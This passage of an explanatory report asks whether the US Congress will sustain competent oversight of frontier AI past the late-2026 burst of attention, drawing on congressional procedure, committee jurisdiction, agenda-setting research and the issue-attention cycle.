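# Scarce attention in Congress and the prospects for sustained oversight of frontier AI

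## The question and the argument for pessimism

The United States Congress writes federal law, funds federal agencies and oversees their conduct. Many more subjects compete for the attention of its 535 voting members than they can take up. Some, such as the defense budget, come back every year. Others get months of hearings after a scandal or a disaster and then lose Congress's attention, sometimes before it has passed a law or assigned an agency to deal with them. The question is whether frontier AI will also lose Congress's attention, or whether Congress will keep overseeing it year after year, with people who understand it.

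Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the firms that build them. The list of firms changes, but in October 2026 senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX as the leading ones, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. The outgoing Republican majorities mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it. In September, after AI companies themselves had issued dire warnings, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with a critical mass of support. Democrats won both chambers in November. They will take control and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating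 the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), and they plan investigations and a large number of bills. President Trump remains in office until January 2029. Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reports that he promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority.

### How Congress works on a subject

A bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so the sponsors of AI bills still pending on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

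Most of the work happens in standing committees, permanent panels that each cover certain subjects. These committees hold much of the policy expertise in Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), because members often sit on the same few for many years. Every committee receives far more bills than it can pursue in detail, and the chair, who always comes from the majority party, decides what it works on. The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses make short statements and answer questions. Hearings gather information and publicity, but a bill can advance without one. The decisive step is the markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

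It is often unclear which committee has jurisdiction over a subject. The House gives its committees two kinds of jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* (2020). Legislative jurisdiction is the authority to receive bills and report them to the House, and oversight jurisdiction is the ability to review a matter through hearings and investigations. House rules describe subjects broadly, so several committees can claim the same one, and they are reluctant to give up their claims. "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs," said one House chairman, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes*.

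AI crosses many of these boundaries. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a guide for congressional staff. The May 2026 version lists fifteen committees that deal with part of the subject, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. The two chambers divide the subject differently.

| Part of the subject | Senate committee | House committee |
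|---|---|---|
| Technical standards (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | Commerce | Science |
| Export controls (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Consumer protection (Federal Trade Commission) | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| Civilian cybersecurity (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
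| Military uses (Department of Defense) | Armed Services | Armed Services |

The choice of agency therefore largely determines which members will supervise it. Of the main bipartisan proposals that Roll Call described in September, one would place AI safety in the Commerce Department, another would set up a testing program at the Energy Department, and a third would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model to be shut down. Each would involve a different set of committees.

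A bill that leaves committee still needs time on the floor. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule. They can bring up widely supported bills under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. They send most other bills through the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of thirteen seats. The Senate is slower because no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Supporters of a contested bill must collect 16 signatures on a motion to limit debate (cloture), wait two days of session, win 60 votes and then allow up to 30 more hours of consideration. Before that, they often need several days and another 60 votes just to bring the bill up. The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, so one senator's objection can force the leadership to spend days on a bill or drop it. Nominations also take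 up floor time. When reporters asked about AI in September, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, cited the tight timeline and other priorities.

Congress also authorizes agencies and programs separately from funding them. An authorization is a law that creates or continues an agency or program and defines what it may do. An appropriation provides the funds, usually for a year. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) explains that an agency may perform only the functions that a statute gives it, but that the statute alone provides no money. A new AI regulator would need both, and would have to seek funding every year. An authorization can be permanent or have an end date, which Congress has used partly to make itself review an agency's work. Congress may still fund an agency after its authorization expires, because the separation between authorizing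 and funding rests on the chambers' own rules.

The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 told congressional committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies that carry out laws within the committees' jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes two ways of doing so, which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named in 1984. In police-patrol oversight, Congress routinely looks for problems itself, as the appropriations subcommittees do when they question agency heads at annual budget hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it relies on others to report problems. In 2014, for example, the press and an inspector general reported long waits at veterans' health facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists, and Congress responded with investigations and a law.

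Committees can question private companies as well as agencies. Every standing committee can issue subpoenas, according to *The Power to Investigate*, a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The rules vary, but in the Congress of 2023 and 2024 most House chairs could issue one alone after notifying the senior member of the other party. Enforcing a subpoena is harder, because a chamber can refer someone who defies it for criminal prosecution but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case. The department declined to prosecute Merrick Garland after the House referred him (Congressional Research Service, 2025). His case was extreme because he was attorney general and ran the department, but it might also decline to prosecute a company's executives if the president were friendly to the company.

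### What counts as competent oversight

Even if a committee summons a chief executive and gets a day of headlines, there may still be nobody in government who can judge whether a new model is dangerous, or act if it is. Competent oversight, as this report uses the term, has four parts.

Sustained oversight needs legal authority, meaning a statute that lets a public body require firms, for instance, to share test results, report incidents or halt a release. Voluntary testing is not enough, because a firm or a later administration can stop it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made roughly this case for his own testing bill in September. He said he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "firm it up".

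Sustained oversight also needs an agency with funding that continues from year to year and staff who can evaluate frontier models themselves. Legal authority and funding may not go together. The executive branch set up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without a statute of its own. According to the Future of Life Institute's guide, committees in both chambers have advanced bills to give it, or a similar body, a legal basis.

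The next requirement is a steady flow of information from the firms to the expert body, and from that body to Congress. Existing law offers many models, including statutes that require agencies to report to Congress once or twice a year and others that require a report when a particular event occurs. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, also conducts its own reviews. Without reports or reviews like these, members learn about AI mainly from the press and the companies.

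Finally, there has to be a committee able to act on what it learns. It needs legislative jurisdiction so that it can report a bill as well as hold hearings, staff who can follow the technical material, and a chair willing to spend the committee's time on it.

All four have to be in place together. An agency with wide powers but no appropriation cannot hire anyone, and a good annual report is of little use if it goes to fifteen committees and none takes responsibility for it. The definition does not depend on how strict the rules are, so light disclosure duties could meet it, and a severe law would fail it if no one had the expertise to apply it. The definition covers both an agency's oversight of firms and Congress's oversight of the agency. For frontier AI, the second can hardly exist yet, because there is no general law and so no agency carrying out such a law for committees to oversee.

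### The argument in five premises

The pessimistic argument holds that Congress will probably lose interest in frontier AI before these four parts are in place. It has five premises.

1. Congress can attend to only a few matters at once. Attention here means the time and effort that Congress spends on an issue, which researchers usually measure by its share of hearings, bills, votes or laws. If the total is more or less fixed, time for AI has to come out of the time for something else. "Attention as a limited resource and how it is measured" examines this premise.

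2. Attention to an issue usually falls after an early peak. The fall need not mean that anyone has solved the problem. "Why attention to a problem rises and falls" deals with the causes, and "Technology issues that left the agenda" with cases.

3. Competent oversight takes years of informed attention. Members and staff have to learn the subject, an agency has to recruit specialists, and a first law may need repair once people see how it works in practice. "What competent oversight requires" takes this up.

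4. Frontier AI will follow the usual pattern. On this view the warnings of September 2026 and the plans for January 2027 belong to an ordinary peak, and an ordinary decline will come after it. "Congress's attention to AI, 2016 to 2026" sets out the record so far, and "Whether frontier AI will fade like earlier issues" asks whether AI differs from its predecessors in a way that matters.

5. Congress will not build a structure that keeps it engaged once interest falls. Such a structure might be a committee with only one subject, or a law with an end date that obliges members to return to it. Four sections bear on this premise: "Why laws come in bursts and what a burst can leave behind", "Committees devoted to one subject", "Laws that force Congress to return to a subject" and "What the proposals for 2027 would leave in place".

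If all five hold, the likely course is that Congress spends a year or two on frontier AI, holds many hearings, and passes either nothing or a law that it then neglects. Other business then takes up its time. The members who learned the subject retire or change committees, and the agency, if there is one, loses out in the yearly competition for funds while few in Congress notice. When the next serious incident comes, new members start roughly where their predecessors did, with more powerful systems to deal with.

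The limit on attention mainly explains why interest in any one issue tends to fall. The pessimistic conclusion depends more directly on three claims: that oversight takes longer to build than a burst of interest lasts, that interest in AI will fade, and that Congress will put nothing in place to continue the work when it does. The argument fails if any one of these is false. An optimist could say that a single well-drafted law would provide most of the oversight needed, that AI will keep returning to the news, or that Congress can keep supervising a subject after losing interest in it, as it does with many others.

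These claims are also uncertain, and all of them together can be much less likely than any one alone. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that oversight takes years to build, an 80% chance that, if so, interest in AI fades too early, and an 80% chance that, if both are true, Congress leaves no lasting structure behind. The probability of the pessimistic outcome is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

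The other 49% would include outcomes in which Congress pays close attention to frontier AI and still does nothing about it, because the argument concerns attention alone. A bill on frontier AI has to get past a Senate that usually needs 60 votes and a president who has dismissed calls for mandatory rules. The parties also disagree about whether legislation is needed. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that in one week of September 2026 the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said AI firms did not need the government to tell them to slow down, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". Most members were about to leave town until after the election.

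## Attention as a limited resource and how it is measured

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that Congress can attend to only a few matters at once. Its attention is limited, but the limit is much tighter on the floor of each chamber than in committees, which hold well over a thousand hearings a year on subjects from crop insurance to weather satellites.

### Why attention is scarce

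Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organizations make decisions, observed that when information is plentiful, the hard part is deciding what to attend to. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner applied this to American government in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Agencies, lobbyists, think tanks, academics and Congress's own research offices send members more information than they can use, much of it slanted. Members have to set most problems aside, and taking one up means ranking it above the others, even if they never compared them.

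That ranking depends on what else is happening, so the same warning can lead to action when the agenda is fairly empty and have no effect when it is full. People are also bad at comparing dangers from different fields. Jones and Baumgartner point out that more Americans died in traffic accidents in the month after 11 September 2001 than in the attacks, yet most people would have recoiled from moving money from homeland security to road safety. The time Congress gives AI in 2027 will depend partly on unrelated wars, budget deadlines and scandals.

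### Parallel committees and a serial floor

Simon also distinguished parallel processing, in which an organization handles many matters at once in different places, from serial processing, in which it handles one or a few at a time. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, find both in American government.

Committees work in parallel, so one can question a general about ship repairs while another marks up a farm bill. Most subjects stay at this level most of the time, where the committee members, agency officials and interest groups who know a subject settle things among themselves, usually by small adjustments. Congress as a whole and the president take up prominent issues one at a time. Large policy changes generally require their attention, though that attention does not guarantee a change.

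*The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Lewallen, 2024) examines whether conflict over an issue at the point of decision affects committees. Lewallen uses the term "serial shift" for the move from many issues in committee to one at the point of decision. He measured conflict in committee by the written "views" that members can attach to a committee's report on a bill, often to record dissent. When members disagreed more about an issue at the decision stage, they also attached more views to committee reports on it. The effect was short-lived, and the evidence was firmest for the environment, international affairs, and science and technology. If AI becomes a party fight on the floor, bipartisan work in committee may get harder at the same time.

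Floor time is more limited than committee time because each chamber has only one floor. The House can create another subcommittee, but it cannot debate two bills at once. In the Senate, one contested bill can delay the others for a week or more.

The Policy Agendas Project, which codes by topic US hearings, bills, laws and other records from the 1940s onward, gives a rough idea of the narrowing. The count of bills below comes from the project's site, and the other totals come from the *Datasets* page of the Comparative Agendas Project, the international network that hosts the American files. The yearly averages are those totals divided by the number of years covered.

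| Record | Years | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 1947–2016 | 463,929 | about 6,600 |
| Hearings | 1946–2021 | 103,077 | about 1,360 |
| Roll-call votes | 1947–2024 | 59,724 | about 770 |
| Public laws | 1948–2022 | 21,968 | about 290 |

Scarce floor time explains only part of the drop from 6,600 bills to 290 laws. Members introduce many bills they do not expect to pass, and others fail because most members oppose them. The laws also include commemorative acts that took almost no time. Still, the table fits Jones and Baumgartner's remark that it is fairly easy to get a hearing and very hard to get policy action, so dozens of hearings on AI would not show that a vote was near.

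### What the hearings file contains

Jones and Baumgartner first traced nine issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, through published records, then extended the work to every subject Congress deals with. Consistency was difficult because indexers, who want to help people find documents, add headings as vocabulary changes and attach several headings to each item. In *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson warn that a researcher who counts items under a heading can mistake a change in indexing for a change in attention. For example, "busing" became a common heading in the 1960s, so a count under that word would miss earlier coverage of school integration.

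The project's coders avoid this by giving each hearing one topic code, for its main subject, and by recoding older records when they revise the scheme. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2023), in *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook*, list the other fields. They include the committee and subcommittee, the date, the number of days and a set of yes-or-no variables:

- **Bill:** whether the record mentions a bill by number or name. Hearings on draft legislation, such as appropriations and defense authorization bills, count as "no".
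- **Appropriations:** whether the hearing dealt with appropriations or budgets.
- **Lawmaking:** "yes" if either of the first two is "yes".
- **New agency:** whether someone proposed creating an agency.
- **New program** and **administration proposal**, which work in the same way.

With these variables, a researcher can separate hearings on a specific AI bill from hearings where executives answer general questions. An increase in hearings on a bill or a new agency would be better evidence that a law was coming than an increase in hearings of all kinds. Each hearing is one record regardless of its length, so measuring the time spent on hearings requires weighting the records by days.

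One of the file's two main weaknesses is delay. The coders work from a commercial index of published hearings that runs one or two years behind, and each update adds hearings from several earlier years. The last year in any release is therefore incomplete. The 2025 release, which the Policy Agendas Project was still distributing in late November 2026, stops in 2021. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the file contains nothing from the years when AI became a major public issue.

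The other weakness is that some hearings never appear. Committees hold closed sessions on national security and on investigations that involve personal privacy, and chairs can decline to release a transcript. Jones and colleagues estimate that 5,000 to 10,000 hearings may still be missing, with the worst gap in the House between 1957 and 1972. They advise researchers to compare percentages instead of counts, which works well if the missing hearings are spread evenly across subjects. Because the missing hearings are concentrated in defense, foreign affairs, public lands and government operations, percentages for the affected years probably understate those subjects and overstate everything else. For AI, the risk is that closed sessions on its military and intelligence uses will be missing.

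### Where a hearing on AI would go

The Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) has 20 major topics and 220 subtopics, none of which is for AI. The international version, the Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook*, has no AI topic or subtopic either.

Coders classify a hearing by its main policy area, so hearings on AI would be spread across many codes. A general hearing on frontier models would probably go under 1709, for computers, cyber security and the internet, along with hearings on hacking, social media and cryptocurrency. Coders put automation and technological change under 1700 and robotics research under 1798. Regulation of self-driving cars goes under 1006, with trucks and ordinary cars, and limits on high-technology exports go under 1803. A hearing on AI and copyright would go under 1522, for intellectual property.

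No ready-made AI series exists. The count for subtopic 1709 is a poor substitute because it includes much unrelated material and omits AI hearings filed under other codes. It is also less reliable than the counts for major topics, since the project trains coders until they agree with earlier coding about 95% of the time on major topics but only about 75% of the time on subtopics. Trainers at Syracuse University put reliability ahead of absolute validity (Maxwell School, *Training Module 1*, 2025). That is sensible for studying seventy years of farm policy, but it can leave a new subject in a category that fits it poorly.

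A researcher can still build an AI series by searching the short text summary in each record. Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson recommend this for subjects that the codes do not isolate, and a student of theirs used it to find hearings on the elderly. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss older hearings on automation or expert systems. It would also return recent ones where a witness mentioned AI only in passing, so someone would have to read the results one by one. A series that counts every mention will rise faster than one limited to hearings mainly about AI. Published counts of AI hearings depend on choices like these, and dividing one of these counts by the project's total would mix two definitions of a hearing's subject.

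The Comparative Agendas Project could add an AI code later and apply it to old records. In 2014 it moved immigration out of labor and made it a major topic. It revised the coding scheme again in 2019 and updated the hearings file to match, according to its *US Codebook Revisions and Dataset Updates* (2019).

### Agenda share and entropy

A topic's agenda share is the fraction of all hearings that are on that topic. *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2021) examines 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all those that committees held in the period. Of these, 309, or 1.4%, were on science and technology. Shares calculated from this sample are approximate because the hearings were gathered committee by committee, not drawn at random.

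To describe the whole agenda, researchers use entropy, a measure from information theory of how evenly a total is spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a topic's share, written as a fraction, and ln is the natural logarithm. H is the sum of p ln p over all topics, with the sign changed. For defense, p is 0.132 and ln p is −2.03, so defense contributes 0.267 to H. The table applies the formula to the hearings in the sample.

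| Topic | Hearings | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 2,873 | 13.2% | 0.267 |
| Government operations | 2,248 | 10.3% | 0.234 |
| Health | 1,476 | 6.8% | 0.182 |
| Energy | 940 | 4.3% | 0.135 |
| Science and technology | 309 | 1.4% | 0.060 |
| Immigration | 83 | 0.4% | 0.021 |
| Fourteen other topics | 13,901 | 63.7% | 1.882 (sum of 14 terms) |
| **All topics** | **21,830** | **100%** | **H = 2.78** |

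H would be zero if every hearing were on the same topic. With 20 topics, its maximum is ln 20, or 3.00, reached when all get equal shares, so a value of 2.78 is high. Raising e to that power gives about 16, which means the agenda was as spread out as one divided equally among 16 topics.

Two hypothetical cases show how H behaves. If a war pushed defense up to half of all hearings while the other topics kept their relative sizes, H would fall to 2.07, equivalent to about eight equal topics. If instead an AI boom tripled science and technology hearings to 927 while the total stayed the same, the topic's share would rise to 4.2%. H would rise slightly, to 2.81, because growth in a small topic makes the agenda more even. The other topics together would lose only 618 hearings, about 3% of what they had.

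Testing whether congressional attention is limited requires totals rather than shares, because shares always add up to 100%. Even if Congress held more hearings on every subject in the same year, some subjects' shares could still fall.

### Whether Congress can make more room

The number of hearings rose during the 1960s and 1970s, stayed high through the 1980s and has generally been lower since the mid-1990s. The sample that Lewallen and colleagues used allows a rough check. If its 21,830 hearings were more than a third of the total, committees held fewer than 65,500 hearings from 1971 to 2010, or at most about 1,640 a year. If the true figure was close to that maximum, the other 36 years in the project's file averaged about 1,040 a year. The file probably exaggerates the contrast, because missing House hearings lower its figures before 1972 and late publication lowers the most recent ones.

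The number of hearings Congress holds is not fixed. Committees held more as the federal government took on more work, and they could do so again for AI, with new subcommittees if necessary. But more hearings would not necessarily bring Congress closer to a law. Lewallen and colleagues also recorded what each hearing was for. Across all topics, 44% considered a proposed solution, such as a bill or regulation, while the rest looked at a problem or at how an existing policy was working. In science and technology, only 31% considered a proposed solution. That share also fell faster than in any other topic, by about four percentage points with each two-year Congress, a pace that would have left very few such hearings by 2010. The estimate is noisy because it rests on only 309 hearings over twenty Congresses, but twelve of the nineteen topics they analyzed showed a significant decline.

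Adding committees also puts pressure on members, because the same 535 people have to fill the seats and nobody can follow two hearings at once. Jones and Baumgartner concluded from earlier research on jurisdictions that overlapping committees bring in more information because no single panel controls the supply. But they expect information from many sources to be harder to prioritize. Fifteen committees already deal with parts of AI, so information about it already comes from many sources.

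Floor time has much less room to grow. Leaders can schedule longer weeks, use quick procedures in both chambers for bills that hardly anyone opposes, and combine several subjects in one law. The Comparative Agendas Project lists 36,366 titles, or major divisions, within public laws since 1948, and a single law may have titles on unrelated subjects. An AI measure could therefore pass as part of a larger bill without its own days of debate. Its supporters would still have to persuade the leaders and committee chairs who control that bill, and many other members would also want provisions in it.

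The premise that attention is scarce therefore holds for the floor and the party leadership, and only loosely for committees. That weakens the pessimistic argument about routine supervision, because budget hearings, agency reports and staff inquiries run in parallel, and a committee can keep them up for years while the leaders attend to something else. The argument still applies to the first law, which needs floor time. In January 2027 a new committee chair can start questioning AI companies without any floor time, but a contested bill to create a regulator will have to compete for it with spending bills, nominations and whatever crisis is in the news.

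## Why attention to a problem rises and falls

The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that attention to an issue usually falls after an early peak, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic version, the "issue-attention cycle", in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He wrote about the public rather than Congress, and gave examples but no measurements. Political scientists who later counted agencies, poll answers and speeches found that peaks are common, but also that some issues stay prominent or come back, and that Congress does not always follow the public.

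### Downs's cycle

Downs divided the cycle into five stages.

1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists and some experts are worried about it, but few other people have noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this point than later, when the public took an interest.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Often after dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, the public suddenly takes the problem seriously. It also expects a quick solution, partly because Americans press their politicians to promise one.
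3. Realizing the cost of significant progress. People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for instance, but millions of people want to drive.
4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that threatens them, and others are simply bored. By then the public has usually discovered another problem.
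5. The post-problem stage. The issue stays in the background, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. He thought an issue was prone to the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if the arrangements that caused it brought large benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not, or was no longer, exciting in itself. One of his examples was poor public transportation, which mainly hurt the urban poor, while car owners and the highway lobby gained from a ban on spending fuel taxes on buses and trains. Power Line, a conservative blog, has pointed out that he expected interest in the environment to last longer than interest in most problems.

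Downs also argued that even after attention declines, an issue that has been through the cycle nearly always gets more attention on average than one the public has yet to discover, because the agencies and programs created at the peak "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for President Johnson's War on Poverty and still running in 1972. Congress replaced the office with a successor agency in the mid-1970s and abolished the successor in 1981, though some of the office's programs, such as Head Start, survived in other departments.

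As Peters and Hogwood (1985) noticed in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Downs did not say whether people realize the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If they realize it beforehand, interest can collapse before the government does anything. If the costs emerge only while an agency is carrying out a new law, that agency already has staff, a budget and clients who will defend it. The second premise could therefore be true of frontier AI without much harm to oversight, provided that Congress legislated before interest fell.

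### What pushes an issue aside

Downs attributed most of the decline to what people learn about the issue, above all what they would have to give up to solve it. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) gave more weight to competition from other problems. They treated public attention as a scarce resource and the places where people debate problems, such as the press, as "arenas" with a limited carrying capacity. A problem needs a steady supply of drama to keep its place in them. Attention to a problem can also grow very quickly because the arenas are linked. A newspaper investigation can prompt a hearing, which gives the newspapers another story.

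Geels and Penna, quoted in *Celebrity status*, summarized the resulting hierarchy in 2015. A few problems become celebrities, a larger number receive moderate attention sustained by professionals and activists, and most remain on the margins. An issue that loses its celebrity can therefore keep moderate attention if enough people work on it for a living.

If cost drives the decline in attention, an issue should fade even when little else is happening. If competing issues drive it, an issue can last until a bigger story arrives. Neither account easily explains why an issue stays in the news for years. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) pointed out this difficulty in *AIDS in the 1980s*, asking how any one issue manages to dominate when competition is so fierce.

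Interest can also fall because people believe someone has dealt with the problem. A new law lets reporters conclude the story and gives members of Congress something to show their voters, even if it changes little. Laws passed after a disaster often just add money to existing programs, without a close look at whether those programs work.

### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue onto the agenda. Thomas Birkland later made the definition strict enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists his criteria: the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible harm, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody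 can know in advance how much attention an event will get.

Some events lead to new laws. According to Birkland's *After Disaster*, the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The spill's damage was plain to see. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less visible effects and produced less concrete results. School shootings repeatedly get onto the agenda but seldom change policy, partly because opponents respond by promoting their own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that a single event rarely opens the way to new policy, and that experience of several events more often does.

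Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes suggests that a federal program can keep a subject on Congress's agenda between disasters by giving members something to discuss. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his book, witnesses at congressional hearings on a particular earthquake or hurricane talked mostly about disaster relief. At hearings not tied to any one event, witnesses on hurricanes still talked mostly about relief, but witnesses on earthquakes talked mostly about the federal earthquake hazards program.

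Even enormous attention may produce only emergency measures. Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19, the first just two days after its introduction. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the immediate effects of the pandemic and did not try to prevent another. They wrote during the crisis, so they could not rule out that Congress would turn to prevention later.

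### Testing the cycle

Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle on the whole federal government. They recorded 2,071 changes in federal organizations that occurred between March 1933 and July 1982 and sorted them by policy area. Each change was an initiation (a new organization), a succession (the replacement of an old one) or a termination (abolition without replacement). They measured political interest by organizational changes rather than budgets because a budget can grow without anyone deciding that it should, for example when more people qualify for a benefit.

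Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. After the peak, much of the activity was rebuilding. In commerce, successions rose from 38% of changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s, as the government reworked New Deal agencies. Peters and Hogwood also reported that activity in five areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which they took as support for Downs's claim that attention settles at a higher level after a peak than before it.

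The 66% figure is less solid than it looks. Their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, which makes later activity look greater. They included education, although its total activity peaked in the 1970s, and left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s. Five areas peaked in the 1940s or 1960s and so have data on both sides. Dividing their changes by the number of years gives these rates:

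| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity settled above its old level in three areas and below it in two, though it did not fall to zero in any of the five. Downs's "almost always" is therefore too strong, at least for organizations.

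Peters and Hogwood then compared the peaks with public opinion. They used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked people to name the country's most important problem, and calculated the average share who named each area in each decade. In seven of the twelve areas that people named, opinion and organizational change peaked in the same decade. In four more, including the environment, organizational change peaked a decade after opinion. In welfare, organizational change peaked first. Government may thus make many of its organizational changes after public concern has peaked, which counts against the idea that everything must happen during the burst. But an average over a decade would hide a scare that lasted eighteen months, and a delay of "one decade" could be two years or fifteen.

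### Spikes, plateaus and returns

The same records show how differently issues can behave. The table gives the percentage of each area's organizational changes that fell in each decade.

| Policy area | 1930s | 1940s | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public works | 53 | 27 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| International affairs | 8 | 32 | 19 | 24 | 17 |
| Natural resources | 26 | 15 | 8 | 22 | 29 |
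| Environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 67 |

Public works fits the pattern of a peak followed by a long decline. Attention to international affairs stayed fairly high after its peak, and attention to natural resources recovered after a quiet period. The environment cannot be classified from these figures because its peak is at the end of the series. Frontier AI cannot be classified either, because nobody can yet know whether the warnings of September 2026 were the peak.

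To tell these patterns apart, a researcher needs figures from well before and well after the peak, divided into periods short enough to show a brief scare. The researcher also needs each issue's share of the total, because counts for many issues rise together when the government is busy. International affairs, for example, had its highest count of organizational changes in the 1940s, when it made up 5% of the total, but it made up 6% of a smaller total in the 1960s.

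The Policy Agendas Project has since made finer comparisons possible. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *Gallup's Most Important Problem*, sorted Gallup's answers into the same topics the project uses for hearings, by year and by quarter. But the poll question measures rank, so an issue can drop because something else became more alarming, even if people are as worried about the issue as before.

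The economy is the usual example of a plateau. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports that "inflation" came first in every wave of a recent series of surveys by Washington University in St. Louis. Only 6.1% to 7.5% of people named it, because the researchers counted exact words, whereas Gallup groups similar answers. Nearly everyone pays higher prices, so inflation does not meet Downs's first condition, and his theory would not predict that people lose interest while prices keep rising. War is another exception. Peters and Hogwood remarked that public boredom could hardly have made the Second World War fade away.

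### When Congress and the public diverge

Salience, meaning how prominent an issue is to the public or the press, often rises and falls with congressional attention, but the two diverged on infectious disease. For each quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, DeLeo and colleagues counted how often five disease terms appeared in the *Congressional Record*, which prints what members say on the floor, and in the headlines and opening paragraphs of the *New York Times*. They then estimated how the counts changed with the number of cases in different outbreaks.

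Mentions of COVID-19 rose with cases in both Congress and the *Times*, but far more in the *Times*. The researchers interpret their coefficients as a rise of about 70% in Congress and more than 300% in the *Times* for an increase of one standard deviation in cases (about 1.7 million). But coefficients in this type of model are normally logarithms, which would mean that mentions doubled in Congress and grew about thirtyfold in the *Times*.

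The divergence is clearer for bird flu and Ebola. Human cases of H5N1 bird flu never exceeded 120 a year, yet floor mentions of disease rose significantly with them, by about 32% for each standard-deviation increase in cases. Coverage in the *Times* did not rise significantly. During the much larger Ebola epidemic of 2014, coverage in the *Times* rose by about 39% for each standard-deviation increase, while the change in Congress was too small to distinguish from chance. One possible explanation is that experts had been warning members about a flu pandemic before most newspaper readers had reason to worry.

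The researchers did not test whether the difference between the two outbreaks was statistically significant, and earlier work had found that both led to substantial policy changes in Congress. Floor speeches also tend to overstate attention, because mentioning a disease takes a member almost no effort. Still, if Congress can worry about a disease that the press is mostly ignoring, a drop in news coverage of AI would not by itself mean that committees had stopped working on it.

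## Why laws come in bursts and what a burst can leave behind

Between 1939 and 1950 Congress made only two minor changes to Social Security, the federal pension program. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged more changes, advisory commissions recommended them, members introduced bills (54 in 1941 alone), and committees in both chambers held hearings and reported legislation. In August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and brought many more people into the system. Spending, adjusted for inflation, had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year, and it grew by 25% in the next one and 37% in the one after that.

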